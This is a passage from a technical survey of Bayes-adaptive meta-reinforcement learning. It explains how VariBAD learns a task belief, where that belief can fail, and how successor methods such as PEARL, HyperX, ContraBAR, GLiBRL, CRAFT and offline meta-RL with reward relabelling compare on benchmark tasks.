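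4. Draw a batch of meta-episodes from the large buffer, 25 at a time in the gridworld, and update the encoder and decoder on the ELBO with a separate optimiser. To draw a value of $m$, compute $m = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The randomness is then separate from $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the gradient can reach the encoder.

The encoder can be trained on old data because the correct belief depends on the history, not on the policy that produced it. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) similarly separates a belief module from the policy, because the best decision depends only on the current state and the belief over tasks. That method trains its belief module with extra information about the task, such as a description, which VariBAD does not need.

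In the combined objective, the return $\mathcal{J}$ depends on the encoder's weights $\phi$ as well as the policy's, so gradients from the policy's loss could train the encoder too. Zintgraf and colleagues usually block these gradients. Each loss then trains its own networks, so the weight $\lambda$ no longer matters and the encoder cannot receive conflicting gradients from the two losses. Training is also faster because PPO, which goes over the same data several times, can reuse the stored means and variances instead of running the recurrent network again for each update.

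They tested this choice on the four-legged robot by letting the policy's loss reach the encoder. Returns improved marginally in the task with a hidden direction, but fell considerably in the task with a hidden goal if the two losses were badly weighted. Training took around 66% longer, about as long as RL². The experiment supports the default mainly for its convenience and speed, since a well-tuned combination of the losses sometimes did better.

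A drawback of blocking the gradient is that VariBAD's encoder learns what helps predict rewards, whether or not it helps the agent choose an action. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an inference network that gets no signal from the policy has to learn from auxiliary objectives such as reconstructing rewards.

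At test time, the agent runs only the encoder and the policy, with their weights fixed. After each step, the encoder uses the new state, action and reward to update the Gaussian, which carries over when a new episode begins. Zintgraf and colleagues suggested using the decoder for planning in future work, and *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) has since combined a planner with a belief learned in a similar way.

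### RL² as VariBAD without a decoder

If we removed the decoder and the ELBO from VariBAD, the policy's gradient would again have to train the encoder. The result would be RL², a recurrent network that processes states, actions and rewards, feeds a policy and learns from return alone.

VariBAD therefore differs from RL² in its extra loss and in what its policy receives. In the gridworld, RL² had a hidden state of 128 numbers, while VariBAD's policy received only the ten numbers that describe the Gaussian. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as a combination of RL² and PEARL, which also represents the task with a distribution but explores by posterior sampling.

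Mikulik and colleagues found on small problems that a memory trained on reward can contain the information a belief requires. Turning that information into accurate probabilities afterwards is harder. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) added uncertainty estimates to recurrent agents that had learned without them, and the estimates were overconfident under several assumptions. A separate loss is one way to avoid this, because it directly penalises the encoder for confident predictions that turn out to be wrong.

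### A run in the gridworld

Zintgraf and colleagues tracked a trained agent's belief over several episodes of one task by plotting the decoder's reward prediction for each cell. At the start, the predictions matched the prior, with a similar chance of reward in every possible goal cell. Each time the agent stepped on an empty cell, the prediction for that cell fell to zero, and the agent moved on to cells it had not yet searched.

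When the agent reached the goal, the predictions for all other cells dropped to zero, including cells it had never visited. The variances fell almost to zero and the means settled at fixed values. In one representative run, this happened after about 25 steps, during the second episode. The variances had risen a little before then, and the researchers suggest that the standard Gaussian may be a poor starting belief and that the agent could learn a better one.

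The VariBAD paper compares the agent's returns with those of three hand-coded strategies. The first knows the goal and walks straight to it, so no other strategy can do better. The Bayes-optimal strategy matches its return from the second episode onwards. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, matches it from the third episode, and posterior sampling needs six episodes.

The Bayes-optimal strategy needs only one episode of search. The first of the agent's 15 moves lands beside the start, where the goal can't be. The other 14 moves can check 14 different cells, leaving seven of the 21. If the agent chooses its route well, those seven all lie on a single shortest path, up the left edge and along the top. If it hasn't found the goal by then, it follows that path in the second episode and stops at the goal, reaching it as quickly as if it had known the position.

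Posterior sampling is slower because many of the agent's steps toward each guessed goal cross cells it has already searched. The agent chooses its route without considering how many new cells it could check on the way.

VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal solution in four of the 20 runs, and RL² found it in none. In the other runs, both methods came very close, but the cells they left for the second episode did not all lie on one shortest path. The difference between the methods is small. If both were equally likely to find the exact solution, all four successes would come from the same method about one time in ten.

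The difference between the agents became clearer after the fourth episode. Both had trained for four episodes per task, but the test ran for six. RL²'s returns fell in the extra episodes, probably because its hidden state became unstable over the longer run. VariBAD's returns held up because further data no longer changed its belief.

### Searching a semicircle

In the sparse navigation task, the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle of radius 1, and the agent receives a reward only when it is within 0.2 of the goal. The best plan is therefore to walk along the semicircle until a reward appears, then go straight to the goal in later episodes.

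VariBAD learned to do this, searching along the edge within a single episode and returning to the goal afterwards. PEARL, in contrast, kept one guess for a whole episode. The semicircle is about 3.1 long, and a reward is available along about 0.4 of it, so an agent that checks one spot per episode needs at least eight episodes to cover the whole semicircle. PEARL eventually found the goal but needed many more episodes than VariBAD. In the example runs that Zintgraf and colleagues show, the goal is at the end of the semicircle, which they found was the hardest place for the agent.

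RL² also adapted quickly here. Both recurrent agents had trained for three episodes, and RL² was less stable than VariBAD when the test continued for 30. VariBAD had a large advantage over posterior sampling on both toy problems, but its main advantage over RL² was stability over long runs.

### Where the parts can break

**The Gaussian may not fit the belief.** After a reward of −0.5 at a speed of 1.0, the cheetah's target is either 0.5 or 1.5. If $m$ were the target speed, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this belief would be centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It would put 58% of its probability between 0.6 and 1.4, which the reward has ruled out.

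VariBAD can partly avoid this because it learns the meaning of $m$. A region of the latent space can represent "either 0.5 or 1.5", and the decoder can turn that region into two possible speeds. The gridworld agent did something similar, since its belief covered up to 21 separate cells. This becomes harder when the tasks form distinct groups that also vary internally. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) argues that a single Gaussian is insufficient in that case and uses a mixture of several. *Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs* (2022) replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution that can have many peaks.

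**One encoder serves every history.** Even the best Gaussian for a given history is out of reach if the encoder's weights, which have to work for all histories, produce a different one. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) separates the two sources of error. If $q^*$ is the best available Gaussian and $p$ the true posterior, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi \,\|\, p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

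A more flexible distribution can reduce the first gap, and fitting each history separately can reduce the second, though this takes more computation per step.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) measured the second gap in a regression problem. For an encoder that averages its inputs, the gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations, and it shrank much faster with a richer summary. VariBAD's encoder is recurrent, so these rates do not apply to it directly. But if its error also shrinks with more data, the belief is least accurate in the first few steps, when the agent most needs it to decide how to explore.

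In **posterior collapse**, a common problem with ELBO training, the encoder's output stays at the prior regardless of the data. The penalty term is then zero, but $m$ contains no information. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) describes this as one extreme of a trade-off between a small penalty and an accurate reconstruction. In VariBAD, the policy would receive the same ten numbers at every step and could not adapt to its task.

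*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) argues that such failures matter more here than in other uses of autoencoders, because the policy relies on the task representation for every action. A smaller weight on the penalty reduces the risk. Zintgraf and colleagues used weights of 0.01 in the gridworld, 0.1 for the cheetah direction task and 1 for the semicircle. With a weight below 1, the loss is no longer a true lower bound, so there is less reason to treat the variance as the uncertainty of a proper posterior.

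Having to choose such settings is a practical weakness. In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) tried three published configurations of VariBAD on a simulated two-joint arm with a hidden target. The best one scored 473.7, and the others scored 104.6 and 20.4.

The decoder may learn details that do not affect which action is best, because the reconstruction loss treats all prediction errors alike. This is a particular problem with images. Choshen and Tamar (2023) found in *ContraBAR* that VariBAD needed too much memory to run on image tasks because it reconstructs whole trajectories. They also point out that if training randomly changes the colours in the images, a reconstruction loss forces the agent's memory to keep track of those colours, although the agent would do better to ignore them.

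Predicting the whole meta-episode can also hurt performance when the input is simple. Rimon and colleagues tested VariBAD in a row of rooms where the agent has to reach a hidden goal in each room, in order. VariBAD scored 158.7 with three rooms, 88.1 with four, 0.9 with five and −11.0 with six. In the four-room version, the decoder wrongly predicted rewards in cells next to the agent, and the agent stayed where it was.

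Training the decoder on a window of only ten steps around the current one made its predictions more accurate for nearby steps and less accurate for distant ones, and raised returns with four and five rooms. In the gridworld ablation, by contrast, predicting only the next step lowered returns. The gridworld has a single goal that could be in any unseen cell, so the agent needs to know about distant cells. In the rooms, it can solve one room at a time, so information about later rooms is of little use until it gets there.

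Zintgraf and colleagues warn of two problems when a new task lies outside the training distribution. The encoder's inference will be wrong, because it learned its prior and its updates from the training tasks. The policy will also be unable to interpret a belief unlike those it encountered in training, even if that belief is correct.

For example, a gridworld agent might face a task whose goal is right beside the start, where no training task had its goal. The encoder has never processed a reward from that cell, so it may produce a Gaussian that decodes to some other goal, and the agent may then walk away from a cell that gives a reward of +1 at every step. Even if the encoder represented the new goal correctly, the policy would never have learned to act on such a Gaussian. The researchers suggest detecting these tasks by comparing the decoder's predictions with the actual rewards, then training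 the encoder, decoder and policy further.

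## Other ways to learn and use a belief

VariBAD learns its belief by predicting rewards and passes it to the policy as a mean and a variance. Other methods change the signal that trains the belief, the form in which the policy receives it, or both. Most target a particular weakness of VariBAD, such as its dependence on frequent rewards or its encoder's errors.

### Task labels and sampled tasks

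*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) trains the belief with task labels. The designer of a simulator usually knows which task it is running, so a belief network can learn to predict that task, or a description of it such as the goal's coordinates, from the history. After one signal in the signal example, the network's average loss is lowest if it outputs a 60% probability for task 1, which is the correct belief. The network learns this without predicting rewards, so it can still learn when almost all rewards are zero. The policy receives features from the belief network, so the agent doesn't need the labels at test time.

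This works only where labels exist, and some labels are of little use. If 1,000 training kitchens are labeled only by number, the network learns to tell them apart, but the numbers do not show which kitchens are alike, and a new kitchen has no number.

In PEARL (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), an encoder turns each recorded step into a Gaussian over the latent task variable and multiplies these Gaussians together. The agent explores by posterior sampling, drawing one vector from the product and acting on it. The policy doesn't receive the variance, so its actions can't depend on how uncertain the belief is. The reinforcement learning loss also trains the encoder.

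PEARL's main advantage is that it can learn from old data. The product of the Gaussians is the same in any order, so the encoder can use steps sampled at random from a buffer. But according to *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, the encoder ignores patterns that only appear over time, and its representation may fit the current policy instead of the task.

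You and Kurniawati point out another problem, which follows from Bayes' rule. If $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the steps seen so far, the exact belief is

$$p(m \mid c_1, \dots, c_N) \propto p(m)^{1-N} \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(m \mid c_t).$$

Each single-step belief $p(m \mid c_t)$ already contains the prior, so the formula has to divide out the extra copies. For the per-step factors alone to give the right product, each must equal $p(m)^{1/N-1}\, p(m \mid c_t)$. This factor depends on $N$, but PEARL's network receives one step at a time, without $N$.

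The precision of a Gaussian is one over its variance, and multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions. Suppose the prior has precision 1 and each step adds 1. After $N$ steps the correct precision is $N + 1$, so each of the $N$ factors must have precision $(N+1)/N$, which is 2 for one step and 1.01 for 100. A network trained on sets of 100 steps would give a belief with precision 1.01 after the first step, instead of 2. Its error is largest early in the task, when the agent most needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

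### When rewards are rare

VariBAD needs rewards that differ between tasks. If only one place gives a reward and the untrained agent rarely finds it, the decoder can predict zero everywhere and almost always be right. The encoder then learns nothing about the task, and nothing trains the policy to search.

HyperX (2021), by some of the researchers behind VariBAD, keeps VariBAD's networks and adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training. The first rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar hyperstates, which are pairs of a state and a belief. In the gridworld, the start is the most familiar cell, but early in training the agent is rarely there with the belief that the goal is in the opposite corner. The policy has to be trained on this hyperstate because the second episode begins in it. The second bonus is larger where the decoder's predictions are worse, so the agent collects more data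 where its belief is poor. Both bonuses have to be reduced to zero by the end of training, because an agent that still pursued them would not be maximising its return.

One of the HyperX tasks has an action similar to Check in the ten-step example. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain, and the agent can see it from the top, but climbing reduces its reward. A policy can learn that climbing is worthwhile only if the agent climbs often enough during training, which the bonuses encourage.

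Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. Their method, SimBelief, learns how similar tasks are, so that a success in one task can help in others like it. It builds on bisimulation, which treats two states as alike if they give the same rewards and lead to states that are also alike. SimBelief applies the idea to pairs of tasks:

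$$d(z_i, z_j) = |R_i - R_j| + W_2(T_i, T_j) + \lVert I_i - I_j \rVert_1.$$

Here $z_i$ is a sample from the belief in task $i$, $R_i$ is the predicted reward and $T_i$ is the predicted distribution of the next state. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. $I_i$ is the output of an inverse model, which predicts the action from the states before and after it. All three models work on a compressed version of the state.

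1. A recurrent encoder summarises the history.
2. One branch turns the summary into a "specific" belief, a Gaussian trained much like VariBAD's, except that its decoder reconstructs only past steps.
3. A second branch turns the same summary into a "latent" belief. Its loss is meant to make the distance between two tasks' latent beliefs match $d$.
4. SimBelief mixes the two Gaussians with equal weight. The policy receives the mixture together with the environment state, and an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains it.

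Zhang and Qian's loss for step 3 subtracts $d$ from the distance between the beliefs but does not square the difference. Minimising the loss as printed would pull all the beliefs together, so their code presumably squares the difference, as earlier bisimulation methods do.

The SimBelief experiments cover six tasks with sparse rewards, with three training runs per method. In one, a point robot has two episodes to find a goal on a semicircle of radius 1, and it gets a reward only within 0.3 of the goal. From any spot on the semicircle, it can check at most about a fifth of the possible goals. In another, the cheetah's target speed is between 0 and 3, and the reward is zero unless its speed is within 0.5 of the target. Trying speeds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 is enough to find a reward. Both tasks are ambiguous until the agent finds a reward.

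The other tasks use a walking robot with varying physics and a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, pushes a cube or picks one up. The reaching target lies in a 30 cm cube, and the gripper must come within 5 cm of it. That region is about 2% of the cube's volume, so an agent that could not see the target would have to check more than 50 places in its 150 steps. However, Zhang and Qian list the target position among the agent's observations in this task, and if the policy does receive it, the agent has nothing to infer.

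SimBelief did consistently well in all six tasks and adapted better than RL², VariBAD, HyperX, PEARL and MetaCURE, which has a separate exploration policy. Its returns also held up better when the target speeds or the semicircle's radius went beyond the training range. SimBelief uses a more data-efficient learning algorithm than VariBAD, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity branch. In an ablation that removed only this branch, returns fell in all six tasks, most in pushing and pick-and-place.

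### Contrastive learning in place of reconstruction

ContraBAR (2023), by Choshen and Tamar, replaces reconstruction with a matching problem. A recurrent network summarises the history. A second network receives this summary, the agent's next actions and several candidate observations, and is trained to pick the one the agent really observed next. The other candidates come from elsewhere in the data.

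To do this as well as possible, the network must compare how probable a candidate is given the history with how probable it is overall. In the signal example, the signal appears in 50% of all steps. After one signal, the probability of another is 52%, a ratio of 1.04. With a lead of eight, the probability is 59%, a ratio of 1.18. The network can produce these ratios only if the summary contains the belief.

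The wrong candidates determine what the summary has to contain. If one shows the robot in a place it could not have reached in a single step, the network can reject it from the position alone, without any belief about the task.

ContraBAR's policy receives the summary vector directly, with no separate mean and variance. Because it has no decoder, researchers cannot plot the belief cell by cell the way Zintgraf and colleagues did for VariBAD.

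### Exact inference with linear task models

You and Kurniawati avoid both the amortisation gap and posterior collapse in GLiBRL by making the predictions linear in the task variables. The reward model is

$$r = \phi(s, a, s') \cdot w + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network that outputs a list of features and is shared by all tasks, and $w$ is a list of weights that differs from task to task. The transition model has the same form. Within a task only $w$ is unknown, so inferring it is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution.

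Let $C$ be the matrix with one row of features per step, $\mathbf{r}$ the observed rewards, and $M$ and $\Xi$ the prior mean and precision of $w$. The new precision and mean are

$$\Xi' = C^\top C + \Xi, \qquad M' = \Xi'^{-1}\left(C^\top \mathbf{r} + \Xi M\right).$$

With a single feature, a prior mean of 0 and a prior precision of 1, a step with feature value 1 and reward 2 gives a precision of 2 and a mean of 1. After three such steps, the precision is 4 and the mean is 1.5. A step with feature value 0 changes neither. The order of the steps does not matter because their contributions add up, so GLiBRL, like PEARL, can learn from old data.

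GLiBRL has no encoder, so it has no amortisation gap. It also doesn't need the ELBO, because the probability of the data has a closed form. Leaving out constants, the reward part for one task is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log|\Xi'| + \nu' \log\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\Omega'\right|\right),$$

where $\Omega'$ grows with the part of the rewards that the regression can't explain and $\nu'$ grows with the number of steps. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the unexplained part small, while the first term discourages large features. No term pulls the belief back towards the prior regardless of the data, as the ELBO's penalty can.

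GLiBRL also infers the size of the noise, whereas ALPaCA, an earlier method with the same linear structure, takes it as known. When You and Kurniawati fixed the noise in advance, the errors in predicting the next state were much larger.

The inference is exact only for this model, which does not suit every task. The precision $\Xi'$ depends on the steps the agent took, not on the rewards it received. In the gridworld, a visit to an empty cell rules out one of 21 possible goals, while a visit to the goal identifies it. In GLiBRL, the two visits would change the precision by the same amount if their features were the same size. The rewards affect the uncertainty only through the noise estimate, which scales all of the uncertainty by the same factor. This limitation matters less when every step gives an informative reward.

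The policy also receives only the means of the belief, because You and Kurniawati found that training became highly unstable when they gave it the covariances. In Meta-World, the means are 392 numbers, compared with ten for VariBAD's policy in the gridworld. GLiBRL rescales the means for rewards and for transitions to a length of nearly one. In the one-feature example, this would make the means after one step and after three steps almost identical, although the evidence is very different. With hundreds of features, the direction of the vector can still change as evidence arrives, but nothing in the training makes it represent uncertainty. The rescaling still produced most of the gain in an ML10 comparison of possible policy inputs, in which the raw means did badly.

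On the running tasks, GLiBRL scored at least as high after 1 million training steps as RL², VariBAD and Melo's transformer agent did after 10 million, and up to 1.5 times as high. Part of this gain comes from the SAC algorithm, which the other three do not use. GLiBRL also scored up to 1.8 times as high as PEARL, which uses SAC and trained for the same 1 million steps.

GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of the compared methods on the held-out skills of ML10 and ML45. You and Kurniawati also ranked seven methods on each held-out skill throughout training and averaged the ranks. On ML10, MAML was slightly ahead with an average rank of 2.25, GLiBRL had 2.50, and VariBAD was last with 3.94. On ML45, GLiBRL led with 2.32, MAML had 2.48, and VariBAD was joint last with 3.83.

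### Inferring the task without actions

VariBAD's encoder processes the agent's actions along with its states and rewards. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* raises the concern that this ties the belief to one policy. Its method, CRAFT, infers the task from states and rewards alone, so it could also learn from demonstrations with no recorded actions.

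The encoder half of a transformer processes the states and the decoder half processes the rewards. An attention step then combines them into a five-dimensional Gaussian, whose mean and variance go to the policy. The belief model is again trained by prediction, but it predicts only the next reward and, in one version, the next state. The policy's gradient does not reach the belief model. The penalty term uses a fixed prior, which in VariBAD made the variance rise again after the agent had found the goal.

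The method assumes that the effect of an action is visible in the next state and that the reward depends on the outcome. This is reasonable in Meta-World, where one controller moves the same arm in every task.

Elsewhere, dropping the actions can create ambiguity. Suppose two tasks differ only in that one of them reverses the robot's controls. With the actions, the agent can tell the tasks apart after a single move. Without them, it only observes a robot moving left and right, which fits both. The policy also enters the belief update, because the probability of the next state becomes

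$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, \text{history})\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

When the agent records its actions, the policy cancels out of the odds between tasks. If the actions are left out of the record, the correct belief depends more on the policy, unless the states and rewards already contain all the evidence about the task.

The paper reports success rates on ML10 for CRAFT, VariBAD and SDVT, an extension of VariBAD that divides tasks into subtasks and also trains its policy on imagined combinations of them:

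| Method | Training skills | Held-out skills |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 69% | 19% |
| CRAFT, also predicting states | 58% | 18% |
| SDVT | 66% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% |

CRAFT did much better than VariBAD but did not beat SDVT on new skills. VariBAD had the highest success rate on one of the training skills, the reaching task, at 49% against CRAFT's 40%. The paper does not test the same transformer with actions included, so the gain over VariBAD may come from the transformer rather than from leaving the actions out.

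### A belief in a transformer's prompt

*Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa, 2026) gives a decision-pretrained transformer a belief as an additional input. The longer 2025 version describes two phases of training.

1. A variational autoencoder learns a Gaussian belief about the task's rewards from steps that a random policy recorded. Its prior at each step is the previous belief, as in VariBAD, but its decoder reconstructs only past rewards.
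2. A transformer receives the recorded steps, the belief and a query state, and learns to output the best action for that state. The researchers supply the correct action during training.

In a new task the recorded steps start out empty, and the agent adds its own experience as it acts. The weights stay fixed.

The autoencoder computes the belief from steps that are also in the transformer's prompt, so the belief adds no information and can help only by making that information easier to use. In Darkroom, a gridworld with a hidden goal, a simpler alternative that trained a single transformer to predict both actions and rewards did worse than the two-phase version, so a separate belief was useful there.

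The transformer still learns to imitate the best action for a known task, so even with a perfect belief it would sample from the posterior and never choose an action like Check. Dippel and colleagues say that their policy is not Bayes-optimal, but they attribute this to the belief covering rewards and not transitions.

In Darkroom, the Heuristic Transformer found new goals faster than a decision-pretrained transformer without the belief. The gap was larger in a harder version of the grid, which the researchers describe as 16 times as complex, where the plain transformer often failed to find the goal and hardly improved with more training. The belief also helped in a 3D maze with camera images. The Heuristic Transformer still did better when 20% or 40% of the agent's moves went in the wrong direction. These random slips are equally likely in every task, so they make the goal harder to reach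 but add no ambiguity about where it is.

The results on four standard running, hopping and swimming tasks complicate the explanation. Each environment is a single fixed MDP, so the agent has no uncertainty about the task, as the longer paper acknowledges. The version with the belief still scored 5% to 15% higher than the one without it, for example 3,565 against 3,099 with the two-legged walker. This gain must come from the belief network's extra capacity or its summary of the recent past, and some of the advantage in Darkroom may have the same source.

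### Planning with a learned belief

de Vries and colleagues add planning to a learned belief in VariBASeD (Variational Bayes-Adaptive Sequential Monte-Carlo Planning for Deep Reinforcement Learning). It learns the belief with a variational method, as VariBAD does, and plans with sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that generally works as follows.

1. Start many simulated copies of the agent, each with the current state and belief.
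2. In each copy, choose an action, use the model to generate a reward and a next state, and update the belief.
3. Give each copy a weight that reflects how promising its future looks. Duplicate the copies with high weights and drop the others.
4. After a few rounds, choose the real action from the first actions of the surviving copies.

In the ten-step example, the copies that start with Check soon have a definite belief and a high expected reward, so they survive. The planner can find out by simulation that checking is worthwhile, but a policy trained only by trial and error has to check many times in real training runs to learn this.

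de Vries and colleagues found in small, preliminary experiments that performance improved when they shifted computation from training to planning. They suggest that planning also gives the network more informative targets to learn from. They leave longer histories and more varied tasks to future work.

Planning relies more on the learned model than VariBAD does. A planner would steer the agent towards any reward the model wrongly predicts, such as those VariBAD's decoder predicted in the four-room task. A planner also needs predictions of the next state, which most of the VariBAD experiments left out.

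### Which methods faced ambiguous tasks

A method can do well on common benchmarks without having to act under lasting uncertainty about its task. In the cheetah direction task, the reward is the speed in the hidden direction, so a single move forward shows whether forward is right. In Meta-World's reaching task, a single reward value is consistent with a sphere of possible targets, but if the reward depended only on the distance to the target, the rewards at four well-chosen positions would determine the target exactly. Each episode lasts several hundred steps, so the target is uncertain for only a small part of it.

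| Method | What trains the belief | What the policy receives | Ambiguous tasks in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humplik and colleagues | Task labels | Features of the belief network | Yes, hidden targets |
| PEARL | The reinforcement learning loss | One sampled vector | One, a point robot with a hidden goal |
| HyperX | Reward prediction, with bonuses during training | Mean and variance | Yes |
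| ContraBAR | Picking out the real next observation | Summary vector | Yes, hidden goals |
| SimBelief | Prediction and similarity between tasks | Mixture of two Gaussians | Yes, but perhaps not the reaching task |
| GLiBRL | Exact probability of rewards and next states | Rescaled means | No, dense rewards only |
| CRAFT | Prediction from states and rewards | Mean and variance | No, dense rewards only |
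| Heuristic Transformer | Reconstruction of past rewards | Belief and recorded steps | Yes, except in the running tasks |
| VariBASeD | Variational learning | Belief and the results of planning | Small, preliminary tests |

The results for GLiBRL and CRAFT therefore show that a better belief model can identify tasks more accurately when evidence is plentiful, but they provide little evidence about exploration. SimBelief and the Heuristic Transformer were tested on tasks with hidden goals, but their papers compare them only with other trained agents. In a grid with one hidden goal, researchers can calculate the Bayes-optimal return, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for VariBAD, and measure how much of the remaining gap to that return a new method closes.

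## Recorded training data that cannot tell tasks apart

VariBAD and most of its successors learn from data that the agent collects itself during training. In robotics or medicine this can be too expensive or too dangerous, and researchers may have only recordings from earlier work. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on such recordings without new interaction. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2021) adapts VariBAD to this setting. Its data are the complete training logs of many ordinary agents, each trained on a single task. On the semicircle with a hidden goal, each agent learned to walk straight to its own goal. The meta-agent doesn't know where the goal is, so it has to search, which no agent in the logs learned to do.

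### One task or two

Suppose the log of task A shows an agent walking to a blue circle and receiving a reward, and the log of task B shows an agent doing the same at a yellow circle. These logs are equally consistent with two tasks that each reward one circle and with a single task that rewards both, if the two agents followed different policies. Dorfman and colleagues call this problem MDP ambiguity.

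VariBAD's decoder can predict a reward at both circles, whatever the value of the latent task variable, and make no error on either log, so the encoder gets no signal to separate A from B. When the trained agent reaches the blue circle in a new task and receives no reward, it should infer that the reward is at the yellow one. But neither log contains an unrewarded visit to a circle, so the encoder has not learned to make this inference, and more logs of the same kind would not teach it to.

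A network could still tell the two logs apart by the agents' routes, because the agent in A always heads for the blue circle. A network trained to predict task labels would learn this cue. The cue is misleading at test time, when the route depends on the agent's own choice. An agent that happened to try the blue circle first would conclude from its own route that it was in task A.

The odds rule for updating a belief about the task can leave out the policy only because the same agent would act in either task. In the logs, a different agent acted in each task, so every recorded action is evidence about the task. Actions no longer provide this evidence when a single agent acts in all the tasks.

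### When the logs identify their tasks

The formal definition compares distributions of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The data are ambiguous if, for some pair of tasks $i$ and $j$, a single MDP could have produced the data for both under two different policies. Otherwise they are identifiable.

Whether the data are identifiable depends on which MDPs the learner considers possible. If it knew that every task rewards exactly one circle, the two logs would be identifiable, because no possible task could have produced both. Neural networks don't have this rule built in, so Dorfman and colleagues looked for a condition that works for any set of possible MDPs. They call a state-action pair identifying for two tasks if the tasks give different rewards or different next-state probabilities there. The data are identifiable if, for every two tasks,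 their logs share at least one identifying pair.

Suppose one MDP explained both logs. It would have to behave like task $i$ at the shared pair, because log $i$ contains that pair, and also like task $j$, because log $j$ does. The two tasks behave differently there, so no such MDP exists.

If the learner allows every possible MDP, the condition is also necessary. Without a shared identifying pair, a single MDP consistent with both logs can match task $i$ on every state-action pair in log $i$ and task $j$ on every pair in log $j$. These requirements never conflict because the tasks agree on every pair that appears in both logs.

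Dense rewards usually meet the condition. A cheetah with a target speed of 1 and another with a target of 2 both pass through a speed of 0.5 as they accelerate, and their rewards there are about −0.5 and −1.5. Sparse rewards often don't meet it, because the tasks differ only at their goals and each trained agent visits only its own goal. The same distinction applies to transitions. A change in a walking robot's body affects almost every step, while the position of a hole affects only the steps where the robot tries to insert a peg, and a skilled robot never tries the wrong places.

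The condition requires only that shared pairs have some positive probability, but a learner needs more than that in practice. In the gridworld experiment, each data-collecting agent recorded about 1,000 episodes and began with random moves, so the agents almost certainly stepped on each other's goals. Training on the unmodified logs still gave poor results. The decoder's best prediction for a cell is the share of recorded steps there that earned the reward. If 95% of the steps onto a cell came from the agent whose goal it was, the decoder would initially predict a reward there with a probability near 95%, when the correct probability is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

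### VariBAD on recorded data

VariBAD trains its policy with an algorithm that needs fresh data from the current policy. Dorfman and colleagues replaced that algorithm with off-policy ones, which can learn from old data. They used deep Q-learning for the gridworld and soft actor-critic for tasks with continuous actions, and prepared the recorded data for these algorithms with their state relabelling procedure.

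1. Train the encoder and decoder on the logs with the ELBO.
2. Run the encoder through each recorded meta-episode and store the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ after every step.
3. Replace each recorded state $s_t$ with $(s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$.
4. Train the off-policy algorithm on the result, as if it were data from an ordinary MDP.

A BAMDP's reward is an average over the belief about the task, while each log contains the reward of one task. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the recorded rewards average to the BAMDP's reward if the data consist of whole trajectories, for the same reason that RL² does not need to apply Bayes' rule.

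The proof assumes that the same policy acted in every task, which is untrue of logs from separately trained agents. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each of $v$ tasks rewards a different one of $v$ actions with 1, and the log of each task contains only its rewarded action. In the combined data, every action always has a reward of 1. With ten tasks and ten attempts, the predicted return of a policy trained on these data is therefore 10. When the policy acts in a task, however, it has to find the right action by trial and error, and no policy can average more than 5.5.

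### Replaying policies and relabelling rewards

Dorfman and colleagues propose two ways to make the data identifiable. **Policy replaying** collects new data by running the trained agents in each other's tasks. For each recorded trajectory in a task, it runs a randomly chosen trained policy there. In the two-circle case, the agent trained on task B now also walks to the yellow circle in task A and finds nothing. The logs from both tasks then contain the steps that distinguish them, and the routes can no longer be used to identify the task because the same mixture of policies runs in every task.

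Policy replaying guarantees identifiable data if, for every two tasks, each original log contains at least one identifying pair. If no agent ever reached a circle, replaying the agents' policies in other tasks would not help. The main drawback is that the agents must be run again in the training environments. That is impossible if only the logs remain, so Dorfman and colleagues offer policy replaying as a guideline for collecting data in the first place.

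**Reward relabelling** achieves the same effect on existing logs when the tasks differ only in their rewards. It copies a trajectory from one task into the data of another and recalculates the rewards with the second task's reward function. For example, the trajectory of the agent that walked to the yellow circle becomes a trajectory of task A, with no reward at the end. The method requires the reward functions of the training tasks, which Dorfman and colleagues consider a mild requirement because designers usually write these functions themselves. It does not work when the transitions differ, because the recorded next states would be wrong for the other task.

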